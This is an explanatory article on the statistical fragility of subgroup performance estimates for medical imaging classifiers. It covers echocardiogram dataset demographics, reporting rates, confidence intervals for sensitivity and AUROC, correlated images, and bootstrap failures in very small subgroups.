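# Why subgroup analyses of medical imaging classifiers are statistically fragile when subgroups are small

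## What a subgroup analysis reports, and why subgroups are small

A medical imaging classifier is a program that predicts from a scan, such as a chest X-ray or heart ultrasound, whether the patient has a given condition. Developers measure how well it works on a test set of patients whose scans were not used in training and who have a reference diagnosis, often an expert's reading. A subgroup analysis repeats the measurement separately for test patients who share a demographic attribute (sex, an age band, race or ethnicity) or a combination of attributes.

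The aim of a subgroup analysis is to establish subgroup validity, which *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (Feeney, Williams and colleagues, 2025) defines as evidence that a model is suitable for use in the subgroups of interest. A good overall result does not provide this evidence, because it mostly reflects performance in the largest group. But the subgroups that people most want to know about often contain only a few dozen patients, and sometimes only four.

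### From a scan to a score to a decision

Most classifiers first produce a score, with higher values meaning that the condition is more likely. For a heart ultrasound, or echocardiogram, that score can combine many predictions, since a routine examination yields many videos and still images. PanEcho, a model developed on scans from Yale New Haven Health, takes four clips of 16 consecutive frames from each video, averages the four predictions, and then averages over all the patient's videos. SAMIL, a model that detects a narrowed aortic valve (aortic stenosis), uses still images and the first frame of each video, and has learned to give some images more weight than others. Both models produce one prediction per scan, so a dataset with half a million images may offer only a few thousand data points. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) lists ignoring this structure,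 for instance when patients have different numbers of images, among the common flaws in how researchers apply metrics.

The classifier then flags every scan that scores at or above a cut-off and clears the rest. Positives are the test patients who have the condition according to the reference diagnosis, and negatives are those who do not. Sensitivity is the share of positives that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of negatives that it clears.

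Moving the cut-off raises either sensitivity or specificity and lowers the other. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) collected the package inserts of products approved in Japan. One insert, for a product that detects signs of infectious pneumonia on chest X-rays, gives results at two cut-offs. The test set had 297 images, 106 of them abnormal. The counts and the last column below are calculated from the published percentages.

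| Cut-off | Positives flagged | Sensitivity | Negatives cleared | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 104 of 106 | 98.1% | 70 of 191 | 36.6% | 67.4% |
| 65% | 57 of 106 | 53.8% | 175 of 191 | 91.6% | 72.7% |

Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average, over classes, of the share of each class that the classifier gets right. With two classes it is the mean of sensitivity and specificity. It also works for classifiers with more classes, such as SAMIL, which classifies scans as showing no stenosis, early stenosis or significant stenosis. In TMED-2, the dataset behind SAMIL, 301 of the 599 labelled scans show significant stenosis. A program that labelled every scan "significant" would be right on 50% of them, but its balanced accuracy would be 33.3%, the average of 100%, 0% and 0%. Plain accuracy also depends on the mix of sick and healthy patients,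 so it can differ between two subgroups even when sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

The remaining common metric needs no cut-off. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, gets its name from a plot of sensitivity against 1 − specificity as the cut-off slides from one end of the scale to the other. An equivalent definition is easier to work with: it is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. To compute it, compare every positive with every negative:

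AUROC = (pairs in which the positive scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (number of positives × number of negatives)

Suppose two positives score 0.9 and 0.4, and three negatives score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, which makes six positive-negative pairs. The first positive outranks all three negatives. The second outranks one, ties with one and ranks below one. A tie counts as half, so AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. An AUROC of 1 means that every positive outranks every negative, and random scores would give 0.5 on average.

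A subgroup analysis typically reports several of these metrics. For example, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) computes sensitivity, specificity and accuracy at a fixed cut-off of 0.5, plus AUROC, and compares each subgroup with all the patients outside it. The performance gap is the difference in a metric between two subgroups, or between a subgroup and everyone else.

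### The true value and the estimate

All of these figures are estimates of what matters in practice, such as the classifier's sensitivity among all the patients on whom a hospital might use it, including future patients. Nobody can observe that sensitivity. The test set gives only the sensitivity among the patients in it, and a different sample of patients would have given a different figure.

A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that allows for chance differences in which cases end up in the test set. For the pneumonia product's 104 out of 106, a standard formula for proportions (Wilson's) gives a 95% interval from 93.4% to 99.5%. If researchers drew many test sets and computed an interval from each by a valid method, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. As Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals,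 and power*, the 95% describes the long run of intervals and not any single one, so it is a mistake to read 93.4% to 99.5% as a range with a 95% chance of containing the true sensitivity.

A p-value is a narrower measure, usually of how well the data fit the hypothesis that there is no gap. Suppose an analyst compares women with men and obtains p = 0.03. If the classifier's true sensitivity were the same for both sexes and every other assumption of the test held, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear in 3% of repeated samples. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less. The p-value is not the probability that sensitivity is equal for both sexes, since the calculation assumes that it is. A large p-value does not show that sensitivity is equal either. Greenland and colleagues point out that a large p-value often means only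 that the data cannot distinguish among many competing hypotheses, as is usual in a small subgroup.

Both tools also assume something like random sampling. A test set from one hospital is, at best, a random sample of that hospital's patients, so even a narrow interval doesn't account for how patients elsewhere might differ.

### The composition of open echocardiogram datasets

Feeney and colleagues examined the demographics of six openly available echocardiogram datasets. CAMUS came with no demographic information. EchoNet-Dynamic and Unity give age and a male/female split, but no race or ethnicity. The other three are TMED-2 and MIMIC-IV-ECHO, for which the researchers obtained or linked the records themselves, and EchoNet-LVH, which is divided into four cohorts from two California hospitals and two camera views (PLAX and A4C). The table gives numbers of patients; a dash marks a category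 with no count.

| Dataset | White | Black | Hispanic or Latino | Asian | American Indian | Pacific Islander | Other | Unspecified | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TMED-2 | 488 | 24 | 17 | 41 | – | – | – | 7 | 577 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECHO | 3,012 | 762 | 179 | 115 | 4 | – | 120 | 387 | 4,579 |
| EchoNet-LVH, Stanford, PLAX | 5,077 | 476 | 1,328 | 1,733 | 32 | 177 | 936 | 2,242 | 12,001 |
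| EchoNet-LVH, Stanford, A4C | 3,628 | 313 | 666 | 716 | 13 | 67 | 848 | 1,833 | 8,084 |
| EchoNet-LVH, Cedars-Sinai, PLAX | 697 | 239 | 178 | 85 | 4 | 4 | 83 | 19 | 1,309 |
| EchoNet-LVH, Cedars-Sinai, A4C | 1,468 | 353 | 266 | 105 | 4 | 3 | 146 | 6 | 2,351 |

Sex is much less of a problem because most of the datasets that record it are close to an even split, though the Cedars-Sinai cohorts are 62% and 69% male and TMED-2 is 57% male. None of the datasets identifies transgender or other gender-diverse patients, so their subgroup size is effectively zero.

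Subgroups are small partly because of who attends a given hospital. *MIMIC-IV-ECHO* (Gow, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, has around 525,000 image files from 7,243 examinations of 4,579 patients, of whom 4 are American Indian. The current release, *MIMIC-IV-Echo* (Gow, Pollard and colleagues, 2026), has images from 4,572 patients. It explains that the maintainers could not process every eligible examination, so they went through patients in random order to avoid clinical selection bias. This is a sensible way to represent the hospital, but it means that a group making up 0.09% of the hospital's patients will make up about 0.09% of the dataset. At that rate, a test set would need roughly 114,000 patients to include 100 American Indian patients.

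The dataset then has to supply both training and test data. TMED-2 has three predefined random partitions, each with about 360 patients for training, 120 for tuning and 120 for testing. A test set of that size contains at least 100 scans from White patients, four or five from Black patients, six or seven from Asian patients and between three and eight from Latino patients.

Sensitivity is calculated only from positives and specificity only from negatives, so each subgroup must be divided again by diagnosis. The full TMED-2 dataset, before any partition, has 17 scans from Latino patients: 8 without stenosis, 2 with early stenosis and 7 with significant stenosis. All 7 scans from patients of unspecified race show early stenosis, so specificity cannot be calculated for that group.

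Finer categories make subgroups even smaller, but there are good reasons to want them. The 115 Asian patients in MIMIC-IV-ECHO include 66 recorded as Chinese, 10 as South East Asian, 8 as Asian Indian and 1 as Korean, with 30 recorded only as Asian. Feeney and colleagues argue for the finer labels because a single "Asian" category hides differences such as the higher risk of cardiovascular disease among South Asians. Combining attributes also makes subgroups smaller. Two sexes, four age bands and five racial or ethnic groups make 40 combinations, so a test set of 120 patients has an average of three in each. The software toolbox *meval* (2025) is for performance analyses at this level of detail. In what its developers call a pragmatic approach, the user sets a minimum size, below which the software ignores a subgroup, and a maximum number of attributes to combine. This avoids publishing nearly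 meaningless figures, but leaves the smallest groups unassessed.

Small samples are also common outside echocardiography. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by 2023. Sample sizes were available for the studies supporting 323 of these devices, and the median was 300 patients. If 10% of 300 patients belong to a subgroup and a third of that subgroup have the condition, the classifier's sensitivity in the subgroup is estimated from ten people.

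### How often subgroup results appear in print

The 2024 TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline for studies of prediction models includes a checklist item on performance in key subgroups, but many studies still do not report it.

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) is the largest count for radiology, covering 545 validation studies of 252 commercial products. Of these studies, 392 reported the number of patients in at least two groups by sex, age or race and ethnicity. Only 83 reported performance by group, and 6 of those left out the group sizes, which makes their figures close to impossible to interpret. The remaining 77, or 14% of all 545 studies, reported both performance by group and group sizes.

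Fewer studies gave results by race and ethnicity than by sex or age. Sex was recorded in 366 of the 453 studies where comparing the sexes made sense (this excludes breast and prostate studies, for example), and 59 of the 366 gave results by sex. For age, 79 studies gave numbers by age group, and 40 of them also gave results. For race and ethnicity, 45 studies gave numbers by group, and 8 of them also gave results. Walston and colleagues found no clear evidence that reporting improved over time. The odds that a study included subgroup results rose by an estimated 4% per publication year (95% confidence interval: a 4% fall to a 13% rise).

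Regulators' public documents also contain little subgroup information. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, looked at 903 devices on the FDA's list. They found a clinical performance study on record for 505, of which 145 had information on sex subgroups and 117 on age subgroups. In Japan, Kikuchi and colleagues checked the package inserts of 20 approved radiology products and found no performance results broken down by age, sex or ethnicity.

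### What an overall figure leaves open

A high overall sensitivity guarantees very little about sensitivity in a small subgroup. The minimum it does guarantee is easy to derive.

Let S be the overall sensitivity in the test set and x the subgroup's share of the positives. Overall sensitivity is a weighted average of the subgroup's and everyone else's:

S = x × (subgroup sensitivity) + (1 − x) × (sensitivity in everyone else)

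The subgroup does worst, for a given S, when the classifier catches every positive outside it, so that all the misses fall inside. Setting the sensitivity in everyone else to 1 and rearranging gives

lowest possible subgroup sensitivity = 1 − (1 − S)/x

or zero if that is negative. Take a test set of 1,000 patients with 100 positives, of whom the classifier flags 90. Suppose a subgroup accounts for 200 of the patients but only 15 of the positives. Then S is 0.90, x is 0.15, and the lowest possible sensitivity is 1 − 0.10/0.15, or 33%. The count agrees: if all ten missed patients belong to the subgroup, the classifier found 5 of its 15 positives.

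Using the subgroup's share of all patients, 0.20, would have given 50%, which is too high. The two shares can differ in real data. In TMED-2, Black patients account for 4.5% of the scans but 3.4% of those with any stenosis (16 of 472). Walston and colleagues use the same formula but replace x with the subgroup's share of all patients, so their results are approximate. With an overall sensitivity of 90% and the typical composition of the datasets in their review, the minimum is about 85% for White patients (65% of the cohort), 29% for Asian patients (14%), and zero for Black patients (10%) and Hispanic patients (7%).

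In general, the limit is zero whenever the subgroup's share of the positives is no larger than the overall miss rate, 1 − S. For Black patients in TMED-2, a classifier's overall sensitivity would have to exceed 96.6% to rule out the possibility that it missed every positive in that group. The same formula works for specificity, with x as the subgroup's share of the negatives. The formula gives the worst case but not its probability. It would be unusual for a classifier to find 90% of positives overall and none in one group, but the overall figure alone cannot rule this out.

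The same reasoning gives a much weaker limit for AUROC. Overall AUROC is an average over all positive–negative pairs, while a subgroup's AUROC uses only the pairs in which both patients belong to it. Here x is the subgroup's share of all pairs, which is its share of the positives times its share of the negatives. The subgroup in the example has 15 of the 100 positives and 185 of the 900 negatives, or about 3% of the pairs, so its AUROC could be zero even if the overall AUROC were about 0.97. The overall AUROC can also be lower than that of every subgroup, because it includes pairs drawn from different subgroups. Suppose every positive in group A scores 0.9 and every negative 0.6, while every positive in group B scores 0.5 and every negative 0.2. AUROC is 1 within each group. If the groups are the same size and have the same share of positives, the overall AUROC is 0.75, because group B's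 positives rank below group A's negatives. At a cut-off of 0.55, the classifier flags everyone in group A and misses every positive in group B.

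## Which patients count: the sampling error of a subgroup metric

The same overall figure is compatible with a wide range of performance in a subgroup, so developers have to measure the subgroup's performance directly. The precision of that measurement depends on the metric, because different metrics are calculated from different patients.

### The standard error of a proportion

Take sensitivity first. Give each positive in the subgroup a 1 if the classifier flags the patient and a 0 if it doesn't. The estimated sensitivity is the average of these ones and zeros. If the true sensitivity is p, each patient yields a 1 with probability p and a 0 with probability 1 − p, and the variance (the average squared distance from p) is

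p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent patients add up, so the total over n patients has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get an average divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that, and it measures how far the estimate typically lands from the true value:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For sensitivity, n is the number of patients with the condition, and for specificity it is the number without it. In a subgroup of 100 patients where 10% have the condition, sensitivity is therefore estimated from 10 patients and specificity from 90. If both are truly 90%, their standard errors are 9.5 and 3.2 percentage points.

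The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many patients. A 95% interval extends roughly 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. For a sensitivity of 90%, narrowing the interval to 5 points on each side would require about 140 positives, or 1,400 patients in the subgroup at 10% prevalence. A subgroup of 20 patients with the same prevalence has a 12% chance of containing no positives, in which case its sensitivity can't be calculated.

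### Nine positives out of ten

Suppose a classifier flags 9 of the 10 positive patients in a subgroup. Its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but flagging one more or one fewer would have made it 100% or 80%. A much worse classifier, with a true sensitivity of 75%, would still flag at least 9 out of 10 about 24% of the time.

The simplest confidence interval, often called the Wald interval, puts the observed share p̂ into the standard error formula and goes 1.96 standard errors each way:

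p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 9 out of 10, this gives 71% to 109%. For 10 out of 10, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though a sample of ten patients leaves the true value uncertain.

The Wald formula takes its standard error from the same few patients as the estimate, and it assumes a symmetrical spread that cannot exist close to 100%. If test sets contain ten positives each, a classifier with a true sensitivity of 90% will flag all ten in 35% of them, and each time the Wald interval will miss the true value. Across all possible outcomes, the supposed 95% interval contains the true value only 65% of the time. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, point out that for any fixed n this coverage falls to zero as the true proportion approaches 0 or 1, so the formula works worst for good classifiers.

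Textbooks often advise using the Wald interval only if np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5, or 10. This rule doesn't help much, because p is unknown and coverage can be poor even when the rule is met. Brown and colleagues give a case with n = 40 and p = 0.5, where both products are 20 but the coverage is only 91.9%.

Wilson's interval avoids most of this by working backwards from possible true values. It keeps every p for which the observed share lies within z standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that p:

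|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 9 out of 10, the numerator is 1.092 ± 0.267 and the denominator 1.384, so the interval is 0.596 to 0.982.

| Positives flagged | Wald interval | Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
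| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 84% to 96% | 83% to 94% |

The centre of the Wilson interval is the share of positive patients flagged after adding about two flagged and two missed patients to the data. If the observed share is 90%, the centre is 79% with ten positives and 88.5% with a hundred.

For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or the Jeffreys interval, a similar one derived from Bayesian statistics. Wilson's interval can also have low coverage. If the true sensitivity is 98.3%, a single miss among ten positives puts the upper limit below it, and coverage is 84%. The Clopper–Pearson interval never has less than its stated coverage, but it is wider, running from 55.5% to 99.7% for 9 out of 10. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative". With ten positives, the choice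 of formula moves the lower limit by a few points, but every reasonable choice gives an interval around 40 points wide.

### AUROC depends on both groups

With 10 positives and 30 negatives, AUROC is an average over 300 positive-negative pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because they share the same 40 patients. Each positive appears in 30 pairs, so one positive with an unusually low score may rank below the negative in most of them.

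Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a standard error that allows for this. With A for AUROC, n₁ for the number of positives and n₀ for the number of negatives, it is

standard error = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)}

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both score above the same random negative. Q₂ is the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives. If comparisons that share a patient were independent, Q₁ and Q₂ would both equal A² and only the first term would remain.

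An analyst can count Q₁ and Q₂ from the scores, or approximate them from A alone:

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

These expressions assume that scores follow a negative exponential distribution. Hanley and McNeil tried other distributions and found that the standard error hardly changed. In their example, a reader rated CT images from 109 patients with neurological problems. The standard error was 0.032 with Q₁ and Q₂ counted from the ratings, 0.031 with the exponential approximation and 0.030 from a fitted smooth curve.

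Now take a subgroup with an AUROC of 0.90, 10 positives and 30 negatives. Q₁ is 0.9/1.1 = 0.8182, Q₂ is 1.62/1.9 = 0.8526 and A² is 0.81. The numerator is

0.09 + 9 × 0.0082 + 29 × 0.0426 = 1.400

Dividing by 300 and taking the square root gives 0.068. Treating the 300 pairs as independent would have given 0.017, a quarter of that.

Most of the numerator comes from the last term, which reflects how much the result depends on which ten positives are in the test set. Tripling the negatives to 90 lowers the standard error only from 0.068 to 0.066, and even an unlimited number would lower it only to 0.065. Tripling the positives to 30 instead lowers it to 0.042.

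The normal interval, 0.90 ± 1.96 × 0.068, runs from 0.77 to 1.03, above the maximum possible AUROC of 1. Hanley and McNeil found in simulations that estimates of a high AUROC are skewed towards 0.5, so a symmetrical interval fits poorly. Their rule of thumb is to find the number of independent pairs that would give the same standard error, and to use an asymmetrical interval if fewer than five of those pairs would be ranked wrongly. Here that number is A(1 − A)/0.068², or about 19 pairs, with two ranked wrongly. With 19 pairs, Wilson's formula gives a more believable interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.97.

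If every positive case ranks above every negative one, the estimated AUROC is 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is the same false certainty as the Wald interval for 10 out of 10. The *meval* toolbox normally uses DeLong's method, another standard one, but switches to a method by Newcombe when separation is perfect or the group size is 50 or fewer.

### Balanced accuracy and the rarest class

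Balanced accuracy gives each class the same weight, however few patients it contains. With K classes, where pₖ is the share of class k that the classifier gets right and nₖ the number of patients in that class,

standard error = (1/K) × √(sum over classes of pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ)

A class with a very small nₖ dominates the sum. The table shows this for a subgroup of 100 patients and a classifier with a true sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The last four columns are standard errors in percentage points.

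| Positives | Negatives | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 98 | 21.2 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 90 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 70 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Plain accuracy looks equally precise in every row because it mostly measures performance on the larger class. In the first row, it barely reflects how well the classifier does on positives.

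A third class can increase the sampling error further. Only 2 of the 17 scans from Latino patients in TMED-2 show early stenosis. Misclassifying one of them lowers balanced accuracy by 16.7 points, compared with 4.2 points for one of the 8 scans without stenosis. For a classifier that is right 80% of the time in each class, the standard error is 11.7 points, and the two early-stenosis scans contribute about two thirds of the variance. Adding 100 scans without stenosis would reduce the standard error only to 10.8 points, while adding six with early stenosis would reduce it to 8.4.

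André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that rare classes can be hard to assess precisely even in a large dataset, and that these classes may correspond to uncommon but medically relevant types of disease.

### Several images of one patient

All the formulas so far assume that observations are independent. Two images of the same patient usually aren't. They show the same anatomy, often taken on the same machine on the same day, and whatever causes the classifier to get one wrong is likely to make it get the other wrong too.

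Let ρ be the correlation between the results for two images of one patient. It is 0 if a mistake on one image says nothing about the other, and 1 if the classifier is always right or wrong on both. If every patient has m images, the variance is larger than the simple formula suggests by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each patient contributes m images and results for images of the same patient have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if all the images were independent. This factor, called the design effect, arises because each image adds its own variance plus a fraction ρ of that variance for each of the patient's m − 1 other images. Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent images that would be equally informative.

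Suppose a subgroup has 10 positive patients with 4 images each, and ρ is 0.6. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8, so the 40 images carry about as much information as 14 independent ones. At a sensitivity of 90%, the standard error is 7.9 percentage points, compared with 4.7 from the simple formula with n = 40. Taking more images of the same patients soon stops helping. With 40 images each, the effective sample size is 16.4, and it can never exceed 10/0.6, or 16.7.

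Ying, Maguire and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data*, analysed 200 eyes of 100 premature infants, in whom remote evaluation of images had a sensitivity of 83.7% for eye disease. That figure comes from 49 affected eyes, but these belonged to only 29 infants, 20 of whom were affected in both eyes. Treating the eyes as independent gives a standard error of 5.3 percentage points. The standard error would be 7.1 points if the evaluation were always either right on both affected eyes of an infant or wrong on both. Ying and colleagues describe two methods that account for the actual correlation: generalized estimating equations, a regression technique for grouped data, and a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters, in this case infants.

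Ignoring the correlation between a patient's images also makes tests comparing AUROC between groups find differences too often, as earlier work by Obuchowski showed. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) cites this work and therefore resamples patients together with all their images.

Combining a patient's images into a single prediction is often simpler, and it suits a classifier that supports one decision per patient. PanEcho and SAMIL combine images only within a scan, so a patient with several scans, as in MIMIC-IV-ECHO, still counts more than once. Sometimes the separate results matter clinically. For CT scans of the coronary arteries, *Coronary Evaluation Using Multi-detector Spiral Computed Tomography Angiography* (McCarthy, Thompson and Barton) estimates sensitivity and specificity by patient, artery and arterial segment. *Methods for calculating sensitivity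 and specificity of clustered data* (Genders, Spronk and colleagues, 2012) advises choosing the level that matches the clinical decision, and allowing for correlation if that level includes several observations per patient.

Analysts without patient identifiers can't measure ρ, but they can try a range of values. *Resource allocation under uncertainty and equity constraints in Parkinson’s disease care* does this for 1,813 hospital episodes that may include repeat admissions. It varies the average number of episodes per patient from 1 to 3 and ρ from 0 to 0.5, and records the lowest ρ at which each result would stop being statistically significant. For the 40 images above, the effective sample size would be 25 if ρ were 0.2 and 11 if ρ were 0.9.

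## Bootstrap confidence intervals in very small subgroups

Wilson's formula applies to proportions, and Hanley and McNeil's to AUROC. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, works for almost any metric, so researchers often use it throughout a subgroup analysis. It draws new test sets from the test patients and measures how much the metric varies between them. This treats the test patients as representative of the population, but a group of five or ten can be very unrepresentative.

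### The percentile bootstrap and two variants

The percentile bootstrap produces a 95% interval for a subgroup of n patients as follows:

1. Draw a patient at random, record the patient's score and reference diagnosis, and put the patient back. Do this n times. The resulting resample usually contains some patients more than once and leaves others out.
2. Compute the metric on the resample.
3. Repeat these steps several thousand times.
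4. Sort the results. The interval runs from the 2.5th percentile to the 97.5th.

In the subgroup where the classifier flagged 9 of 10 positives, each draw has a 90% chance of picking one of the nine, so the binomial distribution gives the bootstrap result without simulation. Sensitivity is 100% in 35% of resamples, 90% in 39%, 80% in 19%, 70% in 6% and lower in the remaining 1.3%. The 95% interval therefore runs from 70% (the 2.5th percentile) to 100% (the 97.5th).

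The basic bootstrap uses the same resamples but reflects the interval around the original estimate. If the 2.5th percentile is 20 points below the estimate, the reasoning goes, then the estimate could just as easily be 20 points below the true value, so the upper limit should be 20 points above the estimate. With θ̂ for the estimate and q for a percentile of the resampled results,

basic interval = 2θ̂ − q(97.5) to 2θ̂ − q(2.5)

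For 9 out of 10, this gives 80% to 110%.

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap also takes its limits from the sorted results, but at shifted percentiles. One correction depends on the share of resamples at or below the original estimate, which would be about half if there were no bias. The other adjusts for skewness, estimated by recomputing the metric with each patient left out in turn. For 9 out of 10, André and colleagues' formula selects the 5.2nd and 98.4th percentiles, but the limits are again 70% and 100% because so many resamples share the same few values.

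### Patients missing from the sample

Resampling can only reuse the patients already in the sample. Suppose the classifier always fails on patients with an unusual anatomy, who make up 10% of the subgroup in the population. A sample of ten patients from the subgroup contains none of them 35% of the time. When that happens, no resample contains one either, however many the analyst draws.

The resamples also vary too little on average. For a proportion, the variance among resamples is p̂(1 − p̂)/n, which uses the observed proportion p̂ in place of the true proportion p. Averaged over many samples, p̂(1 − p̂) equals p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n), so the variance is on average 10% too low with ten patients and 20% too low with five.

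Very small groups also have few distinct resamples. If order doesn't matter, n patients can form at most (2n − 1)!/(n!(n − 1)!) of them, which is 126 for five patients and 1,716 for seven. Tasche (2009), in *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves*, uses this count to argue that bootstrap intervals for AUROC should become less reliable with six or fewer positives, and at larger counts if some scores are tied.

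Tasche then tested the intervals in simulations of credit scoring, with borrowers who default as the positives. The true AUROC was 0.716, and each sample had 250 negatives and between 5 and 50 positives. Despite the large number of negatives, coverage was poor with 15 or fewer positives. It was satisfactory with more. An interval based on a normal approximation had better coverage in the smallest samples, but still below 95%. Tasche used the basic bootstrap, usually the least reliable of the three variants, and only 100 samples at each size, so the simulations show only roughly how few positives make coverage poor.

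### Resamples with only one class

Suppose a subgroup has 4 positives and 1 negative, a plausible mix for the four or five Black patients in a TMED-2 test set. A resample contains only positives with probability 0.8⁵, or 32.8%, and only negatives with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. AUROC is therefore undefined for about 33% of resamples, because they have no positive-negative pairs to compare.

With n₁ positives and n₀ negatives among n patients, the share of one-class resamples is (n₁/n)ⁿ + (n₀/n)ⁿ. It depends mostly on the number of patients in the rarer class, so a large subgroup can have the same problem:

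| Patients in the rarer class | 5 patients in total | 20 patients | 100 patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% | 36% | 37% |
| 2 | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| 3 | – | 4% | 5% |
| 5 | – | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The simplest response is to skip these resamples. A run of 1,000 then yields about 670 usable results, and in those the single negative appears 1.5 times on average instead of once. Readers can't tell that a third of the results are missing unless the researchers report it.

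Assigning a value to one-class resamples is worse, because that value can become the lower limit of the interval. Suppose all four positives score above the negative, so that every two-class resample has an AUROC of 1. The interval runs from 0.5 to 1 if the software assigns 0.5 to the one-class resamples, on the grounds that 0.5 means no discrimination, and from 0 to 1 if it assigns 0. Balanced accuracy has a similar problem that is harder to notice. A program that averages over whichever classes are present will report sensitivity alone as balanced accuracy whenever a resample contains no negatives.

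Stratified resampling avoids undefined results. The analyst draws n₁ times from the positives and n₀ times from the negatives, so every resample has the original mix. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) describes this procedure for AUROC in another field. Stratifying suits AUROC because AUROC's true value doesn't depend on the mix. Accuracy does depend on it, so a stratified interval for accuracy omits the chance variation in how many positives a test set contains.

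With one negative, however, every stratified resample contains that same patient, so the interval doesn't account for how another negative might have scored. If three of the four positives score above the negative, AUROC is 0.75 and its standard error across stratified resamples is 0.22. Hanley and McNeil's formula, which allows for a different negative, gives 0.27. The stratified interval runs from 0.25 to 1, and skipping one-class resamples gives the same limits.

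### Perfect results and intervals of zero width

If the classifier flags all ten positives, every resample of them contains only flagged patients, and the bootstrap interval for sensitivity runs from 100% to 100%. The interval for AUROC also collapses to a single value when every positive scores higher than every negative. All three variants fail in these cases because every resample gives the same estimate.

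*Machine-Learning-Based Prediction of Preterm Birth in Women with Huge Uterine Fibroids* reports an AUROC of 1.00, with a 95% bootstrap interval of 1.00 to 1.00, on a test set with only two positives. The paper cautions against taking this as evidence of stable clinical performance.

A more useful statement about a perfect result asks how poor the true value could be. If the true sensitivity is p, the chance of flagging all n positives is pⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% lower limit:

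lower limit = 0.05^(1/n)

For ten out of ten, the lower limit is 74%. For AUROC, the positive-negative pairs aren't independent, so n has to be the largest number of pairs possible without using any patient twice. *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show* applies this method to a blood test for sepsis that separated 53 people perfectly. Treating all 700 pairs as independent would have given a Wilson interval of 0.995 to 1.000. Only 25 such pairs are possible, which gives a lower limit of 0.887. By the same method, the two positives in the preterm birth study give a lower limit of 0.22.

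This method is conservative because it discards most of the comparisons. An alternative is to apply Wilson's idea to AUROC and calculate the standard error from each possible true AUROC instead of the observed one. With 10 positives, 30 negatives and perfect separation, Hanley and McNeil's formula then gives an interval from about 0.835 to 1.

### Limits that jump

With ten positive cases, sensitivity can take only eleven values. A bootstrap limit must be one of these values or, for the basic bootstrap, the reflection of one about the observed sensitivity. The table gives the exact results that an unlimited number of resamples would produce.

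| Positives flagged | Percentile | Basic | Wilson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 70% to 100% | 80% to 110% | 60% to 98% |
| 8 of 10 | 50% to 100% | 60% to 110% | 49% to 94% |
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 100% | 40% to 100% | 40% to 89% |

One missed patient lowers the lower limit of the percentile bootstrap interval from 100% to 70%, and a second lowers it to 50%. Wilson's lower limit falls by 11 or 12 points each time. Two subgroups that differ by one patient can therefore have very different bootstrap intervals.

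Rerunning the bootstrap with a different random seed can change the interval, even on the same data. Suppose the classifier flags 6 of 8 positives. On average, 2.7% of resamples have a sensitivity of 37.5% or less, just above the 2.5% cutoff for the lower limit. With 1,000 resamples, that share falls below 2.5% in about 30% of runs, which raises the lower limit from 37.5% to 50%. Using 10,000 resamples makes this less common, but the limit is still either 37.5% or 50%.

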